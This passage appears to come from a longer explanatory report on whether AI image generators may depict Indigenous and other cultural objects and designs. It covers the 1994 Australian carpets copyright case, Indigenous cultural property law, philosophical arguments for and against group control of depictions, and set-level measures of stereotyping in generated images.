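| Group intimacy | Covered if the object helps bind the group, though pictures are a weaker case than use | Covered | Yes, and it can change its mind |

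For most everyday objects, then, the case for needing permission to make a picture is weak unless somebody owns the design. All the reasons support needing permission when the object is restricted.

### The carpets case

The strongest real example is from the early 1990s, when a company in Perth, Western Australia, imported rugs from Vietnam that carried designs by Aboriginal artists. The company had taken the designs from educational material of the Australian National Gallery and from a calendar published by a government agency, both of which included notes on the designs' spiritual significance. It wrote to an Aboriginal arts association, which apparently never received the letter, and went ahead without the artists' permission.

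George Milpurrurru, Banduk Marika, Tim Payungka Tjapangarti and the estates of five other artists brought the case *Milpurrurru v Indofurn*. The Federal Court of Australia decided it in December 1994.

Part of the hurt came from putting the designs on carpets, where people would walk on images that the artists' communities held sacred. Some of the works also included secret stories of the Dreaming, the time of ancestral creation, that only members of the group concerned understood. The artists also had duties to other people, so the loss wasn't theirs alone. Marika was particularly responsible for the story of Djang'kawu and his two sisters, ancestors who landed at Yalangbara and gave rise to the Rirratjingu clan. She told the court that she held the image "on trust" for the other Yolngu (the Aboriginal people of that region) with an interest in the story.

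The manufacturer had also changed some of the designs to save labor, so that they no longer represented the stories properly. The judge, John von Doussa, accepted that this had caused the artists further humiliation and distress. This complicates the claim that a better likeness is a worse wrong. Close copies put sacred images on the floor, and the altered ones also misrepresented the stories. Similarly, the nurse would still wrong the patient if she posted a diagnosis she had made up. An accurate depiction does not excuse the lack of permission, but inaccuracy can add to the harm.

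Von Doussa called the copying "plainly deliberate and calculated". He awarded A$188,640 to the artists as a group, as they had requested, and ordered the company to hand over the rugs. The sum included compensation for cultural harm and was then the largest award for infringing Australian artists' copyright. He also found that the labels misled customers, who would have assumed that the artists received royalties. The company went bankrupt, and neither the artists nor their families were ever paid.

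The artists won because copyright happened to fit their case. Each design was a particular work by a known person, and the copyright hadn't expired. Many older designs have no identifiable creator, or their creator died too long ago. The law also left the community in the background. The court took cultural harm into account when it set the damages, but it didn't treat the clans as owners. (Who within a community can give consent is a further problem, which Australian courts faced in two other cases of that decade, *Yumbulul* and *Bulun Bulun*.)

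### Imitating a style without copying a work

If an importer today asked an image generator for "a rug in the style of an Aboriginal bark painting" and sent the result to a factory, the picture would probably draw on many paintings and copy none of them closely. The artist would then have little copyright claim against the importer, because copyright protects particular works but not styles. She might still have a claim against the developer for copying her paintings to train the generator. Generators do sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, especially one that appears many times in the training data, and in that case the artist could make the same argument against the importer as in 1994.

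Blame also becomes harder to assign. The Perth company had the notes on the designs' spiritual significance. A collection like LAION takes the picture and its alt text, which may be no more than "Aboriginal art, ochre on bark", but not the gallery's explanation. The person who types the prompt may not know that anyone restricts the design. The developer is better placed to find out, so it arguably carries more of the responsibility, even though it never chose to reproduce the design.

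Less has changed from the community's side. Indigenous customary law often restricts the use of styles and underlying concepts as well as individual works. Marika's duty concerned a story, and a blended picture could touch on that story without copying her print. Such a picture may reveal nothing secret, because the generator has combined the marks without the story that gives them meaning, but it might also reproduce a restricted motif by accident. Only a few people would recognize the motif, and they might not be free to tell others what was wrong. This is a serious problem for rubrics like those Johnson and colleagues wrote with communities, because a published list of features should not include knowledge that only initiated people may have.

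The intimacy account carries over best to image generators, because Nguyen and Strohl developed it for borrowed styles. But it offers moral reasons and no legal claim, and they deliberately do not claim that group intimacy gives anyone a right.

### The law outside Australia

The UN General Assembly passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, with 143 countries in favor. Under Article 31, Indigenous peoples have the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional cultural expressions, and the intellectual property in them. The article's examples include designs and the visual arts. A right to control is stronger than a right to payment, since someone who controls a design can refuse to let others use it. However, the declaration is not a treaty and depends on each country to pass laws that put it into effect, so an artist generally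 can't sue an AI company under Article 31 alone.

In January 2022, Mexico passed a law that treats the heritage of Indigenous and Afro-Mexican peoples as collectively held and aims to curb its appropriation by outsiders. That year, Indigenous artists from Oaxaca accused two American companies, J. Marie Collections and Tuckernuck, of appropriating traditional designs of the huipil, a loose woven tunic. The complaint shows that people apply the property argument to clothing as well as to sacred objects. But it was made against named companies over goods they sold. Someone who generates a picture of a huipil for a slide would be much harder to pursue, and it's doubtful that many people in Oaxaca would want to.

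An international treaty could settle which country's rules apply. Members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, have discussed protecting traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions since 2001. In May 2024, they adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. It requires patent applicants to disclose where such material came from, a requirement that doesn't apply to paintings. A separate text on traditional cultural expressions, which would cover designs, was still a draft in 2025. Countries have long disagreed about basic points such as what it should protect and for how long.

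### Australia and the question of payment

In Australia, the rights Indigenous peoples claim over their designs, objects and knowledge are commonly called Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP). Australian law doesn't recognize ICIP as a legal right, although existing laws protect some aspects of it, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists' Control* (2026). In the carpets case, for example, copyright covered the paintings but not the clans' interest in them.

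Both houses of the Australian Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on August 20, 2026, as Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) describe in *From patchwork to playbook*. The committee tabled its final report on November 24. The report makes more than forty recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, and none of them is law yet.

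*AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) describes the committee's main copyright proposal, Recommendation 31. The committee wants the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rights holders to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. It also recommends openness about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses. The committee doesn't explain in its report how the payments would work.

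The scheme would do little for most of the designs discussed here, because it would pay only people who hold a legal right, and ICIP isn't one. Its wording also refers to large language models trained in Australia, but image generators are a different kind of model, and developers train many of them abroad. The government could widen the scheme when it writes the law.

Payment may also be the wrong remedy. On November 20, the firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic, which Bansal contrasts with the committee's proposal. A payment scheme assumes that training can go ahead if the company pays, whereas a class action would argue that it shouldn't have happened without consent. The difference may matter little to a commercial illustrator, who would probably consent for the right price. But a painter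 who holds an image on trust for a clan may not be free to sell it at any price.

The government has so far said that it favors control. In its response to an earlier inquiry, which the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) reproduces in part, it repeated that it was not considering a text and data mining exception, which would let companies copy works for training without asking. In July 2026, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should train AI on Australian art "without the artist's control". The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) quoted this back to him in a letter in November. But he was speaking of the artist's control, and people who claim ICIP want the community to have control as well.

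The coalition wrote because it believed that the government was changing course. It said the options under study included statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas. In October, the News/Media Alliance (2026) had objected that the plans would reverse the default, so that companies could take content without permission. Both groups lobby for copyright owners, and neither had seen a draft law, since the government hadn't published one (Bansal expects it in early 2027). But the default matters even more for restricted designs than for newspapers. Under an extended collective license, one organization typically signs for all the owners in a field, including those who never joined it, unless they opt out. Elders would then have to find out about the license and opt out for designs they may not want to describe to the people who run the register.

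### Asking permission for training data

Without a law, permission depends on what communities and developers agree. The best-known general guidance is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The alliance wrote them partly in response to the open data movement, which encourages institutions to share as much as they can and pays little attention to who the data are about. The principles don't specify procedures, but a developer who followed them would approach a people before collecting pictures of their regalia, agree with them on which pictures to use and for what, and make sure they benefited.

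Local Contexts, an organization founded in 2010, provides Traditional Knowledge Labels that Indigenous communities can attach to photographs, recordings and museum records. With a label, a community can tell viewers that a picture shows something secret or sacred, that only women should see it, that it is suitable only at a certain time of year, or that nobody should use it commercially. A community can also use a label just to give its name and ask for credit, so the system works for everyday objects too. The labels are requests and have no legal force of their own.

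Labels that mark an object as restricted are often lost when images are collected to train a generator. If a museum posts a photograph of a ceremonial mask with a "secret/sacred" label beside it, the program that gathers training data may save only the picture and its alt text, "carved mask, 1890s". The generator then learns from the photograph as it would from any other. To prevent this, the label would have to be in the image file or its alt text, in a form that software can read, and the people who build the training dataset would have to honor it. The museum could also take the picture offline, but then community members who live far away could not see it.

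Suppose that developers do agree to leave certain designs out. Removing most of the pictures may achieve less than it seems to. On the rough rule from Udandarao and colleagues, in which performance = a + b · log(n), going from n pictures to n/10 lowers performance by

b · log(n) − b · log(n/10) = b · log(10),

whatever n was. A design with 100,000 pictures in the collection would therefore still do as well, after a developer had removed 90,000 of them, as a design that only ever had 10,000. To make a generator incapable of drawing a popular design, the developer would have to find nearly all the copies, including the ones on T-shirts and in the backgrounds of tourists' photographs. Secret designs are easier in this respect, because few pictures of them exist.

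Excluding a design from training data can also make images less accurate. A generator that wasn't trained on the design may produce something vaguely similar, like the generic dumpling in place of banku, and the carpets case suggests that false versions can hurt people as well. For everyday objects, exclusion would be a mistake unless the community asked for it, since generators draw these objects badly in large part because they were trained on too few pictures of them.

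### Refusing prompts

A developer can prevent bad guesses by making the generator refuse some prompts. The simplest method is to block a list of names, but names are a poor guide to what a prompt will produce. A filter for "Chundan Vallam" would have blocked the prompt that Stable Diffusion 3 handled poorly but allowed the English description that produced boats.

Software could instead check each finished picture against a register of restricted designs. Few elders would be happy to send an AI company their people's secret images for the register, but they could send numerical fingerprints, from which the originals would be hard to reconstruct. Fingerprints detect close copies well but are less effective at detecting loose imitations of a style.

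Developers can also refuse too much. Nguyen and Strohl describe a well-meaning outsider who will not borrow anything until a group has given its clear, united permission. Most large groups have no procedure for giving such permission, so the outsider never borrows anything, even if nearly all the members would like him to. An AI company that blocked every prompt about Indigenous objects would have the same problem. Borrowing freely until a group is united in forbidding it is no better, because the borrower would never have to stop. Nguyen and Strohl suggest a looser test, that a considerable number of members say the same thing and hardly any disagree.

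By that test, objections to war bonnets as fashion accessories seem to succeed, because many Native Americans oppose the practice and few, if any, actively favor it. Opinion was more divided over kimonos. In 2015, the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston let visitors try on kimonos, provided by the Japanese broadcaster NHK, in front of Claude Monet's painting of his wife in one. A small group of protesters from several ethnic backgrounds called this appropriation, and Japanese counter-protesters came in kimonos to defend it. The museum stopped letting visitors try them on. Nguyen and Strohl don't say whether it should have, but they object to a procedure that gives a few people a veto over everyone else.

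A broad refusal would also fail people who want to be depicted. If a developer had responded to blind people's complaints about walking sticks by blocking prompts for guide canes, blind people would have disappeared from the slides. Refusal makes sense for designs that a people has asked outsiders not to show, as long as that people can later withdraw the request.

### Taking part on agreed terms

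Some Indigenous people have chosen to work with AI. The Yawanawa of Acre, in the Brazilian Amazon, collaborated with the media artist Refik Anadol on *Winds of Yawanawa*, a series of a thousand digital works released in 2023. Young Yawanawa artists contributed drawings and paintings, which Anadol's studio combined with weather data from the village. The works sold as digital collectibles, and money from the sales went to the community.

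The artist in the EconoTimes report warned that AI could weaken First Nations artists' control over their work. The Yawanawa project is compatible with that warning, because the Yawanawa had the control that other artists fear losing. They knew who would use their drawings, could have refused, and shared in the proceeds, unlike a painter whose work reached a training collection through a gallery's website.

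The project is less helpful as a model for public image generators. Anadol could negotiate with the leaders of one people over one set of works. A company whose generator draws the objects of thousands of peoples would need thousands of agreements, and would have to update them as communities changed their minds. The Yawanawa's agreement also covered only Anadol's project, so it doesn't extend to a stranger who types "Yawanawa painting" into a public generator without asking them.

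## The view that anyone may depict any culture's objects

People who hold this view think that no culture has a veto over pictures of its objects. They think a stranger who types "Yawanawa painting" into a public generator needs nobody's permission, though he may owe the Yawanawa some courtesy, and accuracy if he presents the picture as showing something real.

The view's main defenders care about what colonial powers took. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah grew up in Kumasi, the Ghanaian city whose royal palace British troops looted in 1874, and in *Whose Culture Is It, Anyway?* (2006) he is glad that some of the loot has come back. In *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts*, the Canadian philosopher James O. Young (2008) says that nobody can successfully defend the European seizure of Indigenous land, and that he lives on such land himself. In *Can Culture Be Copyrighted?*, the American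 anthropologist Brown (1998) wants companies that profit from native peoples' music, art or scientific knowledge to pay them. But all three reject a general right to control images and ideas, like the one the Apache tribes claimed over every depiction of their culture.

### Cultures without edges or owners

1. A right to control pictures of an object needs an identifiable owner.
2. Cultures have no sharp boundaries, and many objects come from peoples who no longer exist.
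3. So for many cultural objects, nobody holds such a right.

The Nok sculptures found in Nigeria are more than two thousand years old, but Nigeria's borders were less than a century old when Appiah wrote. Nobody knows whether the sculptors worked for kings or commoners, or whether they thought the figures belonged to a man, a lineage or the gods, but they certainly did not make them for Nigeria. Appiah thinks people find the phrase "cultural patrimony" persuasive because it mixes two meanings of "culture": the things people make, and the group that supposedly owns them.

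Brown also repeats a joke from another anthropologist, Philippe Descola, that American software companies should perhaps be paying Greece, because Western logic got the syllogism from the Greeks.

A group can have authority even if its boundaries are vague, though. Few families could say exactly which second cousins belong to them, but a family can still have a say over a grandmother's letters. The argument is strongest against modern states that claim the work of vanished peoples, and much weaker against Banduk Marika in the carpets case, who could name the clan, the story and the people for whom she held the image on trust. Appiah leaves room for claims like hers about physical objects. He accepts that a community has good reason to want back an object at the center of its religious life, and that victims of theft often have known heirs.

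He is more worried about rights over images. Returning a stolen stool to Kumasi takes one object away from London, but such a right would cover every copy anyone could make. New Mexico has used the sun symbol of Zia Pueblo on its flag since 1925. When the pueblo asked for damages, the legislature refused but authorized a formal apology. Brown points out that the flag doesn't stop anyone at Zia from using the symbol, but he grants that seeing it on license plates is at least an affront to people who believe the design has power of its own.

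### Objects that travelled

1. Objects and styles reach their present form partly through borrowing between peoples.
2. If each people controlled all images of its objects, there would be less borrowing.
3. So control would damage the living cultures that its supporters want to protect.

In Appiah's view, British soldiers destroyed a cosmopolitan collection, among other things, when they blew up the palace in Kumasi. Journalists allowed in beforehand listed Persian rugs, Bohemian glass, English engravings, Arabic scimitars and a London *Times* from 1843. King Osei Bonsu had finished the building in 1822, apparently after hearing about the British Museum. Appiah would like Kumasi to receive art from around the world as well as its own treasures. He also mentions that Matisse showed Picasso a carving by the Vili people of the Congo at Gertrude Stein's home, and asks whether that makes Picasso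 part of the Congo's patrimony.

The mridangam fits this argument too. If its players had fixed the design by law a century ago, Sivaraman's fiberglass version might be illegal.

But armies carried some of the objects that travelled. Appiah admits that many of the treasures in Kumasi were probably war booty as well. The history shows that borrowing enriches cultures, but it doesn't show that every borrower behaved well. Control also doesn't always stop borrowing, since the Yawanawa controlled their drawings and chose to share them.

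### Offense

1. People can be deeply offended by things that others are entitled to do.
2. A picture that offends people can still have value for its maker and its audience, and this value often outweighs the offense.
3. So the fact that a picture offends people isn't enough to make it wrong.

The argument opposes the view that cultural appropriation is wrong because it offends members of the culture. *Cultural Appropriation and Social Recognition* (Kim, 2024) describes this view as common.

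Young takes the terms "harm" and "profound offense" from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Harm sets back a person's interests or violates her rights. Profound offense strikes at her sense of who she is, and the mere idea of the offending thing can be enough to cause it. A member of Marika's clan could be profoundly offended by a carpet in a Perth living room that he will never enter.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts*, Young thinks that even profoundly offensive art is usually valuable, both as inquiry and as part of the artist's self-realization. He thinks this is true even when outsiders use derogatory stereotypes and insiders reasonably object. He accepts restrictions only on time and place. For example, it would be wrong to show in a religious setting a painting that desecrates the religion's symbols. He also asks artists to be respectful.

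The reviewer argues that the comparison is unfair to minorities, who will nearly always lose if a judge weighs their hurt against an artist's self-realization and everyone else's interest in seeing the work. The reviewer also finds no sense of what it is like to be the insider. Stear, writing about protests over people who took selfies in a robe, adds a kind of offense between mild annoyance and sacrilege. The protesters seemed to object to playful treatment of something they took seriously but did not consider sacred.

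These criticisms don't refute the third step, which is only that offense alone isn't enough to make a depiction wrong. Mixed marriages have deeply offended people, but that wasn't a good enough reason to call them off. Whether a picture's value outweighs the offense is a separate question, and the answer will differ between a novel and a decorative doormat.

### Freedom of expression

1. Group control over pictures means that somebody decides which pictures are allowed and can stop the rest.
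2. The people they stop will include members of the group who disagree with them.
3. So group control restricts expression, including that of the people it is supposed to serve.

Brown tests proposals for control by asking what would happen if everyone had the same right. One legal scholar wanted to ban outsiders from using Aboriginal art and symbols, partly because trivial uses can undermine Aboriginal traditions. Brown replies that if trivializing any religion's symbols were illegal, conservative Christians could take legal action against the Native American Church for using Christian symbols in its peyote ceremonies.

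Brown also doubts that strict ownership would restrict the people it is meant to restrict. Some reformers want the law to protect the look and feel of a people's art or music as well as particular works. Once such a rule exists, large companies will want its protection too. Brown asks whether the rule would first silence Sony for imitating the flute playing of the Mbuti people of central Africa, or a new African singer whose first record sounds like Michael Jackson.

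The second premise matters most here because it makes the argument a defense of insiders rather than outsiders. Brown worries about artists like the novelist Louise Erdrich, who draw on native identities to make work that crosses ethnic boundaries. In the workshops on South Asian pictures, a participant from Kashmir wanted to see Kashmiri women without hijabs. A board with power over pictures of Kashmir might agree with her, but she would have no recourse if it didn't.

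In a comment published with Brown's article, the anthropologist David Cleveland objects that Brown's "realism" looks like common sense only to people who already share liberal democratic values. The Hopi, for instance, reserve many kinds of knowledge for particular clans and religious societies, and don't regard open-ended curiosity as a right. The objection is fair if Brown's argument is applied inside a Hopi village, but it has less force for a public image generator, whose users don't live under Hopi rules or any other single set of rules.

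The argument is about control, so it still allows groups to make requests. Brown prefers negotiated compromises between museums and native communities to new legal rights. *Book Review and Chapter* (2003), a review of his later book *Who Owns Native Culture?*, describes the same middle position, based on informal norms of decency and respect. Nguyen and Strohl, who defend the intimacy of groups, also do not claim a right. The two sides may therefore differ less in practice than they seem to.

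### Essentialism, and how Matthes avoids it

Anyone who says that outsiders shouldn't depict an object has to say who counts as an outsider. People tend to do this by listing what real members are like, which treats a varied and changing group as if all its members shared a fixed essence. Critics call this essentialism. In *Reconciliation or Segregation?* (2025), Thierbach-McLean argues that American debates about appropriation have ended up matching cultures to ancestry, as racists have always done.

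If only members of a culture may depict its objects, the people harmed are often members whose belonging is disputed. Matthes (2016), in *Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?*, gives the example of Adrienne Keene, who has criticized the use of headdresses in fashion. Both Native and non-Native people have questioned whether she counts as Native because of her skin color and upbringing.

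Matthes considers five ways of defining membership without an essence and finds none satisfactory. If people belong whenever they say they do, nobody can criticize a New Age enthusiast who declares himself Native American. Young proposes a looser test, that members share enough traits from a pool, which for Canadians includes liking hockey, valuing universal health care and admiring Michael Ondaatje's novels. That list is harmless enough, but Matthes points out that Young's similar list for gay men consists of stereotypes. The objection therefore also applies to Young, since he too defines appropriation in terms of insiders and outsiders.

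Matthes's own solution starts from the harm. Following the philosopher Miranda Fricker, he says that a person suffers a credibility deficit when prejudice makes listeners believe her less than they should. Pictures and stereotypes contribute to such prejudices. Members of dominant groups are often believed more than they should be, so when they depict a marginalized group, even accurately, audiences may come to treat them as the experts. On this account, unequal power keeps some people from being heard, and we can recognize that harm without deciding who belongs to a culture.

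This works quite well for image generators. Suppose a teacher shows her class a generated picture of a braille notetaker that looks like a laptop. A blind pupil says that his has no screen, but the teacher believes the picture. We can see what went wrong without defining the blind community, because the teacher regards the boy as blind and still believes the picture over him. Researchers could measure the effect by showing people such pictures and asking whether they believe the picture or a blind person who contradicts it.

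Matthes's account has two drawbacks. He concedes that it can't fully explain why revealing a secret practice is wrong, because the secret is defined by who may know it, which again requires distinguishing insiders from outsiders. And because the account doesn't define who belongs to a culture, it can't identify whom to ask for permission. People can use it to criticize a picture, but it gives nobody the authority to license one, so on this point Matthes helps the opponents of control more than he may want to. In *Cultural Appropriation and Oppression*, he extends the account to exploitation and offense. Young (2021), in *New Objections to Cultural Appropriation in the Arts*, replies that neither Matthes nor Nguyen and Strohl have made their case.

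### The same worry about AI tests

Essentialism also appears in the tests researchers use to judge AI. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) looked at 57 papers on culture and AI from 2022 to 2024, mostly about language models, and counted the limitations acknowledged in them.

| What they found | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Admitted covering only a few cultures | 40% |
| Used nationality to mark off cultures | 36% |
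| Admitted missing variation within groups | 28% |
| Worried about collecting stereotypes as knowledge | 14% |
| Admitted that their data don't change as cultures do | 12% |

Apart from the figure for nationality, these are minimums, since some papers will have had a problem without mentioning it.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the "facts" software collects from online discussion, such as "in the American Midwest, people call soda 'pop'", are mainly stereotypes, even when they are true. People rarely write down what everyone around them does and instead write down what strikes them as typical of a group, often another group, so these collections reflect the writers' outlook. They can also go out of date. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that come from the city's immigrant, working-class past, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

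Captions on the web probably have the same bias. A tourist is more likely than a rower to caption a photograph of a snake boat "traditional Kerala boat". If so, a generator trained on captions learns partly what outsiders find typical.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers aim for localization, and they don't conclude that anyone may depict anything. Localization is the ordinary software practice of adapting a product to a specific audience and purpose. One of their examples is an image generator that shows the local currency when it draws money. A developer who works this way needs to know that the picture is for, say, a bank's customers in Kochi, but doesn't need a theory of Indian culture.

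### Blocking an object

If a developer responds to complaints by blocking an object, the result depends on whether the object was ever secret.

Brown's argument implies that restricting depictions of public objects would make those depictions less accurate. He expected that if archives closed their records on native peoples, law-abiding historians would comply and an underground literature with worse distortions would take over. The scores for the mridangam suggest that something similar could happen with image generators. Of the five models that Johnson and colleagues tested, only GPT-Image-1 drew any drums that passed. If OpenAI alone had blocked the word, people could still have generated pictures of the drum with the other four models, but the pictures would all have been wrong.

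Blocking would also prevent peoples from using a strategy that some have used before. In the late nineteenth century, Zuni leaders in New Mexico may have had religious objects made for the Smithsonian Institution because they thought the federal government would treat the tribe better if the public saw how beautiful its religion was. More recently, native peoples have used old ethnographic records to revive practices and support land claims in court.

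Blocking a secret design is different because it takes away nothing the public was meant to see. Brown accepts that native groups may restrict what outsiders learn about them, but he objects to withdrawing what is already public, which he thinks is mostly impossible. By his argument, a developer has a good reason to block a restricted design only if it has barely leaked.

### A few companies instead of many artists

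Young's defense of artists like Picasso and Eric Clapton relies heavily on self-realization, which doesn't apply to a company that sells pictures by the million. It does apply to the company's users, but someone who needs a picture of a drum for a slide has less at stake than a novelist who has spent three years on a book. When a picture has so little value as expression, even moderate offense can outweigh it.

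Scale also changes the effect of mistakes. A thousand illustrators who draw a snake boat from memory will get different things wrong, and a viewer who sees several of their pictures may notice that they don't match. If all thousand use the same generator, they will tend to repeat the same mistake, and the agreement between the pictures will look like evidence that they are accurate. Matthes makes a related point about food. He suggests that people seldom object when outsiders cook a culture's dishes because food usually doesn't represent anything, but he allows that a chain as large as Taco Bell may build up a caricature of a people for customers who know little else about them.

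*Putting the Appropriator Back in Cultural Appropriation* (2021) locates the wrong of cultural appropriation in a person's disregard for a culture and its members. This may be another reason to blame the developer more than the user, at least if the company has received complaints and keeps selling the same picture.

None of this strengthens the case for a group veto. Brown expected lawsuits over cultural property to favor the largest companies, which can treat legal fees as a routine expense. Requiring companies to obtain thousands of permissions would probably have the same effect, and leave even fewer companies making the pictures. The arguments for free depiction still apply to the person who types the prompt, but much less to the company, which chooses what the generator draws when the prompt leaves the details open. The company could reasonably be expected to depict a well-documented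 boat correctly.

### Fact and fancy

Even if anyone may depict anything, a picture can still mislead. In 1994, Marlo Morgan published *Mutant Message Down Under*, a best-selling account of religious experiences that she claimed to have had among a group of Aboriginal Australians but had made up. Robert Eggington, a spokesman for the Nyoongah people, called the book cultural genocide. A defender of free depiction can fault Morgan for presenting fiction as fact, without going that far or saying that she should have asked permission.

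The same standard works for pictures. Someone who asks for "a photo of a Chundan Vallam", or snake boat, and puts the result in a geography textbook is telling readers what the boat looks like, so the picture has to match real boats. Someone who draws the boat with wings for a fantasy game isn't making that claim, so the drawing doesn't have to match real boats as long as players can see that it's a fantasy. A picture therefore has to be accurate whenever someone offers it as information, and the community's preferences are advice that an illustrator may follow or ignore.

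A label reading "AI-generated" doesn't meet this standard because it indicates how somebody made the picture, not whether the stern is right. "Imaginary boat" or "checked against photographs" would be more useful, though labels get lost when people copy pictures. The user often can't supply such a label because he doesn't know which parts the generator made up. The warnings that Kiden and colleagues' participants asked for would help him.

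Honest labels also do not prevent some harms. Audiences knew that Hollywood Westerns were fiction, but Young himself accepts that the films' bigoted stereotypes harmed Native Americans.

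## When an accurate picture demeans or stereotypes

An accurate picture can still harm the people it shows. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an American organization for people with dwarfism. The woman leading an image project there had a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on a stage. Viewers might have thought that someone was exploiting the performers for a laugh, so she changed the crop to include the audience, who belonged to the same community. Both versions were accurate, but the new one showed people enjoying a performance together.

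Dignity here means not being demeaned by how one is shown. A picture demeans people if, for example, it makes them look pitiful, ridiculous or childlike. A picture can be unflattering without demeaning anyone, as with a photograph of a tired woman in a queue. People can also take offense at a picture that demeans nobody.

The tight crop of the stage was a fault in one picture, but other faults appear only across many pictures. One picture of a wheelchair user is fine, but if a generator draws a wheelchair whenever someone asks for a disabled person, people who see many of its pictures will get a false idea of disability. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started with 17 stereotypes from an earlier study and kept those that a single picture can contain, such as superhero imagery. It dropped those that only a set can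 show, such as too many wheelchairs.

Correctness also applies at both levels. An image is correct if the things in it are right, and a set of images is correct if it gives a fair idea of the people or objects it stands for.

### The notetaker's keyboard

Blind participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues preferred pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards, but the final rubric also accepted QWERTY keyboards.

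There is a good case for accepting only the braille keyboard. The researchers left out criteria that participants disputed, but participants were consistent about this one. A QWERTY keyboard also makes a notetaker look more like a laptop, and the same rubric rejects laptop-shaped devices with screens.

Even so, the rubric was probably right. A picture of a QWERTY notetaker doesn't demean anyone, but under the all-or-nothing rule it would have failed as completely as a picture with unreadable braille. A blind student who uses this device would have learned that an accurate picture of it was inappropriate. Demeaning people is a reason to reject a picture, but if they would merely have preferred another picture, that is only a reason to use the other one when there is a choice.

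The rubric had no place to record the preference. If a generator drew ten notetakers with QWERTY keyboards, all ten could pass, and the scores wouldn't show that blind people had asked for braille keyboards. A developer could have the generator draw a braille keyboard unless the user asks for QWERTY. A graded score would help too. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* defines preferred representation as the way a community wishes to be portrayed, which is more than an absence of errors. On its five-point scale, a rater could give the braille keyboard a 5 and the QWERTY keyboard a 4.

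### A hundred flawless sarees

Suppose a hundred people ask a generator for "a woman in Kerala", and each gets a picture of a woman in a Kasavu saree. Every picture shows the saree correctly. But many women in Kerala keep the Kasavu saree for festivals and other special occasions, so the pictures together give a misleading impression of how women there usually dress.

The table compares this set with two others, in which the generator draws every garment equally well. All the numbers are invented, including the real shares, which stand for what a survey might find on an ordinary day.

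| | All Kasavu | Equal shares | Real shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasavu saree | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| Another saree | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Tunic and trousers | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Western clothes | 0 | 25 | 20 |
| Pictures that pass an object-level test | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vendi score, by garment | 1 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Distance from the real shares | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0 |

The object-level test can't tell the sets apart, and a better rubric or a more careful rater wouldn't help. If s(x) is the score of a picture x, the result for the set is

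average = (s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(x₁₀₀)) / 100,

and whoever works out each score looks at one picture and ignores the other 99. The Community Scorers have the same limit, because they also score one picture at a time. Adding a criterion against Kasavu sarees would only punish correct pictures.

The Vendi score does catch the problem if the researcher compares the pictures by garment. But it ranks the equal set above the realistic one, because it rewards variety whether or not the variety is true to life. The last row measures how far each set is from the real shares. For each garment, take its share of the set (p) and its real share (q), and then

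distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The first set's score of 0.95 means that 95 of its 100 pictures would have to show something else to match the real shares. This is the only measure in the table that favors the realistic set, but it requires knowing the real shares first.

*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on the image generator of that name, uses a simpler set-level measure, the percentage of general prompts for people that produced homogeneous pictures, as judged by perceived age, gender and skin tone. For skin tone, the figure was 50% with Imagen 2 and 15.48% with Imagen 3. A similar test for clothing would flag the hundred sarees, but if "homogeneous" means that all the pictures match, it would miss a set with 99 sarees and one pair of jeans.

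Set-level measures also depend on sorting the pictures correctly. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two newer generators, warns that warm lighting, soft shadows and makeup can change the skin color that software measures. Clothing is probably easier to sort, though software might label any pale saree a Kasavu.

Matching real-world proportions isn't always the right goal. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a way to steer a set of pictures toward a chosen mix of people. The prompt for "a person suspected of crime" produced mostly people with darker skin without steering, and an almost even spread over six skin tones with it. An even spread may not match any country's population, but matching police records could be worse. If the police suspect some groups unfairly, the pictures would present that suspicion as a fact about those groups.

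A set of images can mislead without demeaning anyone. The Kasavu saree is handsome, and some women in Kerala may be glad to see so much of it. Others may feel, like some of the Pakistani participants who objected to traditional dress, that the pictures make them look backward. The distance in the table is 0.95 in either case, because it measures only how misleading the set is.

### Disabled people in generated pictures

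*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, Qadri and colleagues, 2024) used eight focus groups with 25 disabled people to study how image generators depict disabled people. The generators of the time kept returning a few reductive types, such as sad, lonely or inactive people. Often the equipment was more prominent than the person using it, which participants called dehumanizing. A rubric that checks only objects would miss this fault, because a picture can show a wheelchair correctly and hardly show the person in it. Participants suggested that generators return several different pictures for each prompt.

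In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) tested whether users could fix the problem themselves by writing better prompts. They asked 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs to write and edit prompts on topics they chose, much as they would in everyday use. Editing the prompts mostly failed to improve the pictures. It may work better now because current generators follow instructions better, but users who don't recognize a stereotype still won't try to remove it.

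Mack, Jiang and colleagues studied such users in an experiment with 103 adults in the United States, 35 of them disabled. Participants imagined preparing a presentation about people with disabilities. Each rated ten pictures by DALL·E 3, eight of which contained a stereotype, and later rated them again. Before the second round, some participants read a short guide to the stereotypes. Others saw an AI model's comments below each picture, some got both, and some got neither.

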